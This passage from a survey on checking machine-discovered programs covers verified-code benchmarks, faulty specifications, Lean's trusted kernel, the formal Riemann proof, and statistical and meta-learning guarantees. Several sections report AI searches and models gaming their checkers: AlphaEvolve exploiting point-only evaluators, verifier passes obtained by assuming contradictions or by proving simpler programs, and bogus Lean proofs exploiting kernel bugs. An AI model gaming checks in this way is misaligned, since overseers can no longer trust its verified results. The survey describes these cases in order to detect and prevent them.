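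The precondition can be too strict or too loose. For a program that removes the item at position k from a list, with positions numbered from 0, the right precondition is that k is less than the length. If the author writes "less than the length minus 1", the program may do anything when asked to remove the last item. If the author writes "less than the length plus 1", then when k equals the length, the program must remove an item that doesn't exist. In the extreme case of strictness, no input satisfies the precondition, so every program meets the specification, which is then called vacuous.

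### Scores on verified code generation

Several benchmarks measure how well language models write programs together with proofs, mostly in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) or Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver works out most of the proof, and the author adds hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the author has to construct the proof.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 small programming tasks in Lean and scores code, specifications and proofs separately. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks, a specification that matched the reference for 52.3%, and a valid proof for 4.9%. *CLEVER* (2025), which has 161 tasks, is stricter. It requires the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference, and then to prove its program correct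 against that reference, so the model can't pass by writing a specification that its own program trivially meets. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one task.

Other benchmarks supply the specification and have the model write the code and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications across the three languages. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 whole projects, rather than single functions, with 2,705 specifications, and counts a project as solved only if the model proves every specification in it.

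Two further studies tested agents, which can run Lean and revise their work, on the 2025 benchmarks. *WybeCoder* (2026) ran 16 agents in parallel on each VERINA task and counted the task as solved if at least one succeeded, a measure known as pass@16. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) ran three agents on CLEVER.

| Study | What the model had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
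| Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025 | code, specification and proof, in one attempt | 3.2% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | code and proof, best model for each language | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, February 2026 | code and proof for textbook algorithms, best model for each language | Dafny 42.9%, Verus 24.7%, Lean 14.3% |
| *WybeCoder*, March 2026 | code and proof for VERINA tasks, GPT-5, pass@16 | 64.6% |
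| Sosso and colleagues, May 2026 | code, specification and proof, on CLEVER tasks without faults | up to 96.2% |
| Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026 | code and proof for whole projects | 27 of 43 projects |

The rows differ partly because some tasks are harder than others. CLEVER allows a direct comparison over time. By its own scoring, which includes the faulty tasks, the best result rose from 1 to 59 of 161 tasks in about a year.

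### How weak specifications come to light

Lean accepts any specification that is a meaningful statement, including one for sorting that requires only that the output be in order. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) therefore also scores generated specifications on test cases and on how much their logical parts overlap with those of a reference specification.

VERINA's test cases include deliberately wrong outputs. If the task is to remove position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong ones are [1, 2, 4], which is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an item before the gap, and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes one after it. A specification that accepts any of them is too weak. The median number of such tests per task is 12. They matter for the 52.3% score because, as Sosso and colleagues point out, VERINA's automatic prover rarely settles whether two specifications agree,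 and the tests are used when it doesn't.

Li and colleagues apply the same idea to programs. They built a benchmark from 108 open-source libraries and kept a specification only if the library's original behaviour satisfied it and it rejected altered versions of the code. The order-only sorting specification would pass the first check, because a real sorting routine satisfies it. It would fail the second if the altered routine dropped the last item, because the shorter list would still be in order. After these checks, a language model looked for trivial specifications. For their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues proved in Lean that each clause of a specification can be satisfied, and showed that leaving out any clause allows unwanted behaviour.

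A specification that is too strong calls for a different method, because no program can meet it and a model that fails the task just seems to lack the ability. Ye, Lou and colleagues let agents submit a formal proof that a specification cannot be satisfied or that the reference code violates it, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can't expose a specification that is too weak, since such a specification is easy to satisfy. Weak specifications are still checked against a finite set of wrong answers that somebody thought to try.

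Audits suggest that faulty specifications are common even in curated collections. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Sosso and colleagues' agents found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications in CLEVER, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. An earlier check that used generated inputs to look for counterexamples had flagged only 18 tasks.

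In another 13 CLEVER tasks, the description has more than one reasonable meaning. For example, the answer to "Return the second-largest number" for [5, 5, 3] could be 5 or 3. For the 105 tasks it had not yet matched, the agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a specification for every reading it considered admissible. Of these 290 specifications, 15 were equivalent to the hidden reference. Most of the others were probably not mistakes, so the equivalence test scores models too low. It can also score them too high, because any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent, and a proof of that equivalence passes.

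Even a correct specification may omit something the user asked for. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny solutions passed the verifier, but only 40.3% also passed a language model's check that the program was the requested algorithm. Some solutions passed the verifier by assuming a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Others contained valid proofs about simpler programs, such as a structure for tracking groups of items without the step that makes it fast.

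### Conditions tested only at points

Most program searches have no formal specification, and the evaluator alone determines which answers count as valid. When Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on their 67 problems, they saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the set-up. One loophole arose when the evaluator tested a condition, such as a function being positive, only at separate points, although the mathematics required it to hold everywhere. Another came from using cheap, unreliable language models in the set-up.

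For example, suppose a function must be positive for every x from 0 to 1, and the evaluator tests only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function f(x) = (x − 0.05)² − 0.001 passes, because its value is 0.0015 at 0 and 0.1 and larger at the other test points. But it is negative from about 0.018 to 0.082, with a minimum of −0.001 at 0.05. If the score improves as the function gets smaller, the search will tend to produce candidates that dip between the test points.

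One fix is to bound how far a function can fall between the tested points. The slope of f is never steeper than 1.9 on this range, and no x is more than 0.05 from a tested point, so f can be at most 1.9 × 0.05 = 0.095 below its value at the nearest tested point. If an evaluator requires a value of at least 0.095 at every tested point (or more if the slope can be steeper), any function that passes meets the condition everywhere. This evaluator would reject f, but it would also reject many valid functions, so in practice it needs a finer grid.

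Interval arithmetic is more efficient. It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the true value stays inside. For x between 0 and 0.1, x − 0.05 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, its square between 0 and 0.0025, and f(x) = (x − 0.05)² − 0.001 between −0.001 and 0.0015. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, the program splits the interval and tries again. For x between 0.04 and 0.06, f lies between −0.001 and −0.0009, which proves that f is not always positive. A function passes only when the intervals cover the whole range and the function is proven positive on each one.

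When the answer is a finite list of numbers, exact arithmetic is enough to check it, as it was for AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices. Exact and interval checks can be slow, and a search scores thousands of candidates, so the usual compromise is to use a fast evaluator during the search and a separate, strict check on the winners. This keeps false results out of the final list, but if the search used up its compute exploiting a loophole in the fast evaluator, there may be no valid results left.

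### Numbers on a real machine

A verified program can also fail if its proof assumes that whole numbers have no upper limit, because a computer usually stores them in a fixed number of bits. Binary search, for example, finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the midpoint of the part that remains, which it calculates as (low + high) / 2. If low is 1.5 billion and high is 2 billion, the sum is 3.5 billion, which is more than the largest signed 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647. On many machines the sum wraps round to −794,967,296, and the program looks for an item at a negative position.

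In Verus the author has to prove that such overflows never happen, which Bursuc and colleagues give as one probable reason why models score lower there than in Dafny. In Lean, an author can attach a second implementation to a definition, so that the proof concerns one program and the computer runs another. The grader for Vero screens submissions for this. A proof about source code also relies on the compiler and the processor, unless the proof covers the machine code, as CryptOpt's does.

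### What trusting Lean amounts to

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it. A language model, a person or an automatic tool can produce the proof, and none of them needs to be reliable. Lean turns the proof into a formal object called a proof term, and a small program, the kernel, checks it step by step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this small trusted kernel as a natural fit for reasoning by AI. To accept a Lean theorem, a reader has to trust the kernel and the axioms and understand the statement.

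Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem. Ordinary mathematics uses three: statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects become equal when grouped together. Any other entry is an extra assumption. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short bogus proof that exploited a fault outside the kernel. Its list had a fourth axiom, added by a command that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the proof also relied on trusting the compiler. According to Lean's language reference, each such computation now appears as its own axiom, so a careful reader would notice it.

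The axiom list can't reveal a bug in the kernel. Lean's release note of July 2026 describes one that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. The kernel had failed to check certain arguments in a definition if nothing else mentioned them. A bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, exploited this bug. In *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, says the team pushed a fix an hour after the bug was reported.

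Other people have written kernels from scratch, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean's developers (2026) list the reference kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself, and run a site that compares them. The July bug was not in nanoda, but the proof in the Collatz repository still passed a week-old version of nanoda because it also exploited an unrelated bug there. Independent kernels therefore protect well against accidents, but less well against someone trying to fool all of them or against a search or training process that rewards whatever the checker accepts.

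### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, describes where the zeros lie for a function that governs the distribution of primes. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, certified the proof a day later.

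The first step was to establish that the theorem was the right one, because a Lean file can redefine a symbol so that a familiar-looking line states something easier. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two independent comparison tools confirmed that the proof's statement of the Riemann hypothesis matches the one already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the Mathlib statement 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

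Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the other checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted each one. The five main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that nanoda and another checker, con-leche, accepted the complete proof, and that lean4lean accepted every module. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche and a further checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs resolve the main worry left by the July bug.

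The checkers worked on an exported file that contains the proof but no code that could run and interfere. To confirm that this file came from the published source, someone rebuilt the project on an isolated machine with no network. The rebuilt file matched the original in all of its more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. On 22 November the official kernel had accepted each module but was still checking the complete export.

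This is about as much certainty as formal checking can give, and it depends on the statement being short, public and fixed in advance. A newly discovered scheduling program has none of these advantages. Its specification may be as long as its code, and the same model may have written both. People can also be confident that a proof is correct without understanding it. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet.

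### When Lean covers part of a paper

A formal proof supports only the theorems it contains, and papers often contain claims beyond those theorems. The Lean proofs for the 9/4 exponent and the Kakeya sets cover only part of their papers. Lean doesn't fully cover the Boolean-circuit bound either, and Fakti.bg reports that a separate preprint on it followed on 4 December. The Riemann library also covers the zeros of Dirichlet's L-functions, close relatives of the zeta function, but not the wider families for which mathematicians expect the same result. Claims outside the formal part rest on ordinary written proofs, which carry the usual risk of error.

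Missing steps can also be hard to spot in a formal theorem. An author who can't formalize an older result may add it as a condition, so that Lean checks only that the older result implies the new one. The condition is part of the theorem's statement and doesn't appear in the list of axioms, so readers have to look for it in the theorem itself. The Lean proofs for 3SUM and shortest paths need no such conditions.

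## Statistical guarantees from a sample of tasks

Most discovered procedures come without a proof, and for many nobody could write a specification. Test results can still give a statistical guarantee about how often a procedure fails, if the tests are a random sample of the problems it will face.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a procedure fails on a fraction ε of the problems from some source, and a tester draws n problems from that source, each independently of the others. The procedure passes one test with probability 1 − ε and all n tests with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). This is δ or less whenever ε is at least ln(1/δ)/n. So a tester who sees n passes can conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that

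error rate < ln(1/δ)/n.

Confidence 1 − δ means that a procedure with an error rate above the bound, ln(1/δ)/n, would pass all n tests with probability at most δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.3%. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the bound only to 0.7%, but halving it at a fixed δ takes twice as many tests, and no finite number of tests brings it to zero.

The rule that n is prime if it divides 2^n − 2 is wrong for 247 numbers below a million, an error rate of 0.0247%. A random sample of 1,000 numbers below a million has about a 78% chance of containing none of the 247 (0.999753^1000). A tester who finds no errors in that sample can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3%. The real rate is about twelve times lower, but the rule is still incorrect. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, the tester would need about 12,100 random numbers below a million, or about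 533,000 below a billion.

The bound requires random sampling and independent tests. The search for a primality test scored the rule on every number from 2 to 340, which is not a random sample of any larger set. The formula gives 0.9% for n = 339, but that bound does not extend to larger numbers, so the perfect score implies nothing about 341. Tests are not independent if, for example, a benchmark's 1,000 questions are rewordings of only 50, because a procedure may pass or fail all versions of a question together. The bound is then closer to (ln 20)/50, or 6%, than to 0.3%.

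### The price of picking one candidate from many

The bound also assumes that the tester fixed the procedure before drawing the tests. A search that tries enough candidates and keeps one that passes may keep a bad one that passed by luck. A program that is wrong on 1% of problems passes 1,000 random tests with probability 0.99^1000, about 1 in 23,000. Out of a million such programs, about 43 would pass every test.

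A union bound accounts for choosing among many candidates by adding up each one's chance of passing by luck. If there are M candidates, the probability that any of them has an error rate of ε or more and still passes all n tests is at most M·e^(−εn). This equals δ when ε = ln(M/δ)/n. For n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and M = 1,000,000, the bound on the error rate is 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for a single candidate. The bound grows only with the logarithm of M, so choosing among a million candidates raises it by a factor of 5.6, and about 5,600 tests bring it back to 0.3%.

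Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, use the same argument for programs, where M is the number of programs that anyone could write. An alphabet of A symbols allows A^L programs of length L. With confidence 1 − δ, every program of length L that passes n random tests has an error rate of at most

(L ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / n.

The primality rule takes 22 characters of Python. With an alphabet of 128 characters, 1,000 passes would put its error rate below 11.7%, regardless of how the search found it. A program of 2,000 characters would need about 970,000 passes for a bound of 1%. Testing the finished program on 1,000 fresh problems takes much less work, because the first formula then applies and it does not depend on M.

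The accuracy guarantee for short programs doesn't extend to neural networks. Singhal and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise prime numbers, using 100,000 examples, until it classified all of them correctly. On new numbers of the same length it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A short program that fitted the same examples would have had a guaranteed accuracy above 99%. The network's parameters allow so many different behaviours that fitting the examples narrows them down very little.

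Singhal and colleagues had GPT-5 write up to five programs from 100 examples and used another 100 examples to pick the best. For 100-digit numbers, the winning program scored 100% on 10,000 new cases. The guarantee for the selection step is weak, with a margin of 35 percentage points for five candidates and 100 examples. The 10,000 new cases are much stronger evidence, and if every answer was right, they imply an error rate below 0.03%. They don't show that the program is sound, because the primality rule "n divides 2^n − 2" would very probably have scored 100% as well, even though some composites also satisfy it. Those composites become rarer as numbers get longer.

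### Scoring again and again on one test set

A guarantee based on counting candidates holds only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the test problems. In a program search the list does depend on them, because each round edits the programs that scored well in earlier rounds. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the guarantee then no longer holds, because the test set isn't a fresh sample for a candidate that earlier scores helped to shape.

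*The Ladder* (2015) studies an attack that uses the information leaked by competition scores. A competition has 12,000 yes-or-no labels and computes public scores on 4,000 of them. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept submission is slightly better than chance on the 4,000 labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. After 4,000 random submissions, the vote scores about 71% on the public labels but still 50% on the other 8,000, because the attacker has learned nothing about them.

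Dwork and colleagues measure in bits how much information the feedback leaks. If k bits can describe all the feedback so far, at most 2^k different candidates could come next, so the feedback counts as a choice among M = 2^k candidates, or about a million for 20 bits. An evaluator that reports how many of 1,000 tests a program passed reveals up to 10 bits each time. After 100 rounds, the bound only guarantees that a program with a perfect score has an error rate of at most 69%, which is useless. This is a worst case, and the actual overfitting may be much smaller. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) investigates what property keeps overfitting small in the work of automated research agents.

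The simplest remedy is to use a new test set for every round, but this takes many problems. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the test set sizes needed to measure T models to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If all the models are fixed in advance, one set of ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) problems is enough. For 100 models, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 41,500 problems. If the models are chosen one after another and each gets a fresh set, the total is 100 times as large, about 4.1 million.

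Dwork and colleagues offer a remedy called Thresholdout that needs less held-out data. The analyst works freely on the training data, and a program compares each candidate's average there with its average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the program reports only that they are close, which reveals a single bit. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. A held-out set of n problems can then be used to answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, if the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than n².

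Automated research agents often use one validation set both to steer the search and to pick the final answer. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, in which picking the final submission by its test score instead raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes, when defining this gap, that no other way of picking a candidate can give a better test score. So the 9 to 13 points are the most that better selection could have gained, and a real selection rule would gain less.

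### Tuning an algorithm on sample problems

Many procedures have a numerical setting, so the number of candidates M is infinite and a bound that depends on ln M gives no guarantee. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) sets out a framework for this case. It consists of a computational problem, an unknown distribution over instances of the problem, a family of algorithms, and a cost between 0 and H for each algorithm on each instance. The user draws m instances from the distribution and picks the algorithm with the best average cost on them.

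One of their examples is the knapsack problem, choosing the items with the greatest total value that fit into a bag of limited size. One rule packs items in decreasing order of value/size^ρ, so ρ = 0 ranks them by value and ρ = 1 by value per unit of size. Any two items of different sizes swap places at only one value of ρ. An instance with 100 items has 4,950 pairs, so a sample of 1,000 such instances has at most 4,950,000 swap points. All values of ρ between two neighbouring swap points give the same packing on every instance. The infinitely many values of ρ therefore amount to fewer than 5 million different algorithms on this sample.

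The theorem needs a measure that doesn't depend on the particular sample. The usual one is the pseudo-dimension, the largest number d of instances that can each be given a target cost so that, for every subset of those instances, some algorithm in the family exceeds the targets on exactly that subset. If the sample size m is at least c(H/ε)²(d + ln(1/δ)), where c is a fixed constant, then with probability 1 − δ every algorithm in the family has a sample average within ε of its true average. The algorithm that does best on the sample then has a true average within 2ε of the best in the family. For the knapsack rules and similar greedy methods, d grows only logarithmically with the number of items.

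Since the guarantee covers the whole family at once, it holds no matter how many times the same instances are used for scoring. Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues (2019), in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?*, stress that their bounds hold whether a person or a program does the tuning. They extend the counting argument to many other algorithms, including methods for aligning DNA sequences and folding RNA. A tiny change in a setting can change an algorithm's result abruptly, but for any fixed instance, a limited number of boundaries divide the possible settings into regions, and within each region the performance follows a simple formula. The gap between the sample average and the true average therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N training instances.

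These guarantees require the family of procedures to be simple enough. The survey *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) warns that, in the extreme case, a complex family can memorise solutions to its training instances. A program search that may write any code comes close to that extreme.

The sample also has to resemble the real problems. In 2016 the American communications regulator ran an auction to buy back broadcasting licences, and a greedy rule set the order in which stations left the bidding. The designers chose the rule by trial and error on synthetic instances they thought were representative. Gupta and Roughgarden offer their theorem as an after-the-fact justification of that search, but it can't show that the synthetic instances resembled the real auction.

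### Bounds for learned learning rules

In meta-learning, the sample consists of whole tasks. Jonathan Baxter formalised this in 2000 with a task environment, an unknown distribution that generates tasks, each with its own data. A learning rule is general in this sense if it does well on new tasks from the environment.

The main tool is PAC-Bayes. Before seeing any data, the user chooses a probability distribution P over the candidates, called the prior. For a candidate with prior probability p, the term ln(1/p) replaces the ln M in the earlier formula. The two are equal if all M candidates are equally likely, but a good prior makes the term smaller for plausible candidates. When the learner returns a distribution Q over candidates h, the term becomes D(Q‖P), the average under Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), which measures how far Q has moved from P.

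Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, apply this twice, once within each task and once across tasks. In their theorem, the meta-learner learns a distribution R over priors, having started from a distribution R₀ that it fixed before seeing any data. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every R at once:

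er(R) ≤ (1/n) Σ E[êrᵢ] + (1/n) Σ √( (D(R‖R₀) + E[D(Qᵢ‖P)] + ln(2n·mᵢ/δ)) / (2(mᵢ − 1)) ) + √( (D(R‖R₀) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

The symbols mean:

- n is the number of training tasks, and the sums run over tasks i = 1 to n.
- mᵢ is the number of examples in task i.
- P is a prior drawn from R, and E is the average over such draws.
- Qᵢ is the distribution that the learner returns after starting from P and training on task i.
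- êrᵢ is the average loss of Qᵢ on the training examples of task i, where each loss lies between 0 and 1.
- er(R) is the expected loss on a new task, after the learner draws a prior from R, trains on the new task's data and faces a fresh example.

The theorem assumes that one unknown distribution generates every task, past and future, independently of the others. It gives no guarantee for tasks from a different distribution.

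More examples per task shrink the second term but not the third, which depends on the number of tasks. Even if R equals R₀ and δ is 0.05, the third term is 0.28 for 50 tasks, 0.20 for 100 and 0.07 for 1,000, where the worst possible loss is 1. This theorem therefore can't give a strong guarantee for a learning rule trained on a few dozen tasks, however much data and computing each task receives.

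Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, use the same tool for optimisers, which search step by step for the lowest point of a function. In one example they learn the Heavy-ball method's step size, which determines how far it moves downhill, and its inertia, which determines how much of the previous move it repeats. They choose settings that do well on average over sampled functions, whereas the classical choice is the settings that do best on the worst function in a class. They also bound the average performance on new functions from the same source.

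The loss of a diverging optimiser can grow without limit, while many PAC-Bayes theorems require a bounded loss. Sucker and Ochs therefore let the user set a required probability of convergence and trade it against speed. Even when they set this probability to 1, the learned settings provably outperform related settings derived from worst-case analysis. Both the training and the guarantee cover a fixed number of steps. Other researchers keep worst-case guarantees by restricting a learned optimiser to downhill steps, for which convergence proofs exist, but such methods work only for particular algorithms and problems.

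### The argument for exact learning

All these guarantees concern an average over problems from one source. György and colleagues argue that AI systems make mistakes in deduction because they are optimised for such averages. They use the term "exact learning" for the strict alternative, which requires correctness on every valid input.

Statistical learning is efficient because inputs too rare to appear in training hardly affect the average error. Suppose one rule answers yes only when all d input bits are 0, and another always answers no. Both are linear classifiers, and about d² random examples are enough to learn one with an average error below 1/d. But reliably telling these two rules apart takes on the order of 2^d examples. For d = 100, learning takes about 10,000 examples, while telling the rules apart takes about 10^30.

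A learner could be designed to favor the right rule from the start, but general-purpose learners are not. Standard neural networks treat the answers yes and no alike, and many treat all input positions alike. György and colleagues prove that, because of this symmetry, such a network needs on the order of 2^m random examples to learn to tell whether one m-bit number is at least as large as another. They also cite a case in which researchers set a transformer's weights to solve a logic problem exactly, and further training on the same kind of problem made it inexact.

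The proposed remedies change what the learner sees. A teacher who knows the target rule can choose the examples, and 2d + 2 well-chosen examples are always enough for one type of linear classifier in d dimensions. A learner can also propose a rule and ask for a counterexample. In one experiment, a model trained on logic problems with every reasoning step written out scored 100% on problems like those in training. On problems from another generator, where earlier models trained without the steps had fallen to chance, it scored 99.9%, which is still not exact.

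György and colleagues accept that ordinary training may keep working, and that ever larger models and benchmarks may remove the remaining mistakes, but they argue that even a rare mistake is unacceptable if it can cause a catastrophe. They also address the objection that nobody could check whether a network is exact, since even comparing two m-bit numbers involves 2^(2m) possible inputs. They reply that a goal can guide research even where success is hard to confirm.

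The strongest objection is that a learned system doesn't have to be reliable if a checker rejects its errors. They concede this for formal problems, where a bad guess wastes time but never produces a wrong answer. They worry instead about translating ordinary language into a formal statement. One translator they cite was right 76% of the time on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 support both sides. Claude, a learned system, helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean checked the proof, so nobody had to rely on Claude being right. But the formal statement already existed, so the proof didn't depend on a translation either.

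In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem that no method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone. They therefore trained small networks on traces that show what an expert program reads, writes and does at each step, but not its internal state. After training on 25 traces of binary addition with numbers of at most 3 digits, networks correctly added 5,000-digit numbers, which takes up to 50 million steps.

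Papazov and colleagues do not treat these tests as proof. They built a faulty adder that matches the expert on every input of up to 3 digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such programs, an input length up to which agreement guarantees agreement on all inputs. Instead, they extracted a small machine with a finite number of states from each trained network. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then wrote proofs that these machines add, multiply and simulate other programs correctly on inputs of any length, and the researchers checked the proofs. Extending these results to the networks requires assuming that each network's internal states never drift too far from those of its extracted machine, and the evidence for that assumption comes from tests.

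## Meta-learned learning rules on unseen tasks

A learned learning rule can't be proved correct without an exact specification, and Amit and Meir's bound is loose with only a few dozen training tasks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from held-out tests. Researchers freeze the rule, use it to train new models on tasks outside its training set, and compare the results with those of a good hand-designed rule.

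### The inner update and the outer objective

Let θ be whatever the outer loop learns, and w whatever changes while the learner works on a single task. The outer loop chooses θ to minimise

the average over training tasks i of Lᵢ(wᵢ(θ)),

where wᵢ(θ) is the result of the inner loop on task i, and Lᵢ is the loss on that task, usually on examples that the inner loop didn't use. The main methods differ in their inner update:

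- MAML: wᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)
- RL²: w_(t+1) = F(w_t, latest observation, action and reward; θ)
- Learned update rule: w_(t+1) = w_t − U(g_t, …; θ)

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced MAML. Its θ is a set of starting weights, and its inner loop is one or a few steps of ordinary gradient descent with step size α. Suppose there is one weight and two tasks, with losses w² and (w − 3)²/2, and α is 0.5. A model trained on both tasks at once settles at w = 1. One step on the second task then moves it to w = 2, leaving a loss of 0.5. MAML starts at w = 3, which already solves the second task. One step on the first task leads to w = 0 from any starting point, so MAML solves both tasks after one step.

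*RL²* (2016) uses a recurrent network with weights θ and a memory w that it carries from one step to the next. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the weights as the slow part, because they change only once every K episodes, while the memory adapts at every step. The outer loop trains the network on its total reward over all K episodes, so the network learns to explore early. In an unfamiliar maze, for example, spending the first episode looking for the exit raises the total reward.

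A learned update rule uses a small neural network U, with parameters θ, to compute what to subtract from a model's weights w at each training step t. U takes the gradient g_t and can also use other inputs, such as running averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent is the special case U = αg_t, where only α is tuned. U usually applies the same calculation to every weight, so it can train models of any size, whereas MAML's starting weights fit only one network architecture.

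### Memorising the training tasks

A meta-learner can score well on its training tasks without learning to learn. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, give an example in which each task is one object. The learner sees a few images of the object, each labelled with its rotation from a standard pose specific to that object, and then has to give the rotation in a new image. With only 50 training objects, a network can recognise each one and recall its standard pose. It then ignores the task's examples and fails on a new object, whose standard pose it hasn't memorised.

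A network can learn to ignore a task's examples whenever the question alone shows which task it belongs to. The usual image-classification benchmarks prevent this by shuffling labels. The same character is class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next, so a network has to look at the examples. Other problems do not allow shuffling. If each task is one patient, for instance, nobody can assign prescriptions to symptoms at random, so a network could memorise its training patients and ignore a new patient's medical history.

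With memorisation, unlike ordinary overfitting, the network still does well on new images of the training objects, so only tests on new objects reveal the problem. In the rotation problem, the runs that memorised had a lower training error than the runs that learned to use the examples, so a search that kept the network with the best training score would keep one that had memorised.

To detect memorisation, Yin and colleagues measured MAML's accuracy on the training tasks before the inner update. When the labels depend on the task's examples, a network that has not yet seen those examples should do no better than chance. High accuracy before the update, together with low accuracy on new tasks, indicates memorisation.

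They reduced it by adding a penalty to the outer objective. The weights that stay fixed within a task become random variables with learned means and spreads. The penalty is β·D(q‖r), where q is the distribution of these weights, r is a standard normal distribution, and D is the same measure as in Amit and Meir's bound. Storing 50 standard poses in these weights moves q far from r and raises the penalty a lot, while working the pose out from the examples raises it little. The network memorises if β is too small and can't store enough to do the task if β is too large. A PAC-Bayes bound motivates this form of penalty.

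For the classification tests, Yin and colleagues turned off the label shuffling, so that each class kept one label throughout.

| Test on new tasks | MAML | MAML with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, 20 classes, 1 example each (chance 5%) | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Handwritten characters, 20 classes, 5 examples each | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| Photographs, 5 classes, 1 example each (chance 20%) | 26.3% | 43.6% |
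| Photographs, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Rotation angle, mean squared error (lower is better) | 5.39 | 2.26 |

The gains on photographs are less impressive given that choosing the class of the most similar example scores 41.1% and 51.0%. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises all the weights alike, did not solve the problem. For a different meta-learner on the rotation task, it cut the error only from 8.48 to 6.86, while the new penalty cut it to 2.89.

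### VeLO

A learned update rule takes gradients as input instead of questions, so it is less able to memorise answers. It can still overfit to the kinds of model and run lengths in its training set. The largest early test of this was VeLO, a learned optimiser meant to replace hand-designed ones such as Adam, the standard choice for training neural networks.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) is a learned optimiser trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). For each block of weights, a recurrent network takes in statistics such as average gradients, the current loss and the fraction of the run completed, then sets up a tiny network that updates each weight in the block. The training tasks combined randomly chosen model types, datasets and sizes, and included image classifiers, language models and other learned optimisers. *VeLO* was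 trained to minimise the training loss at the end of each run.

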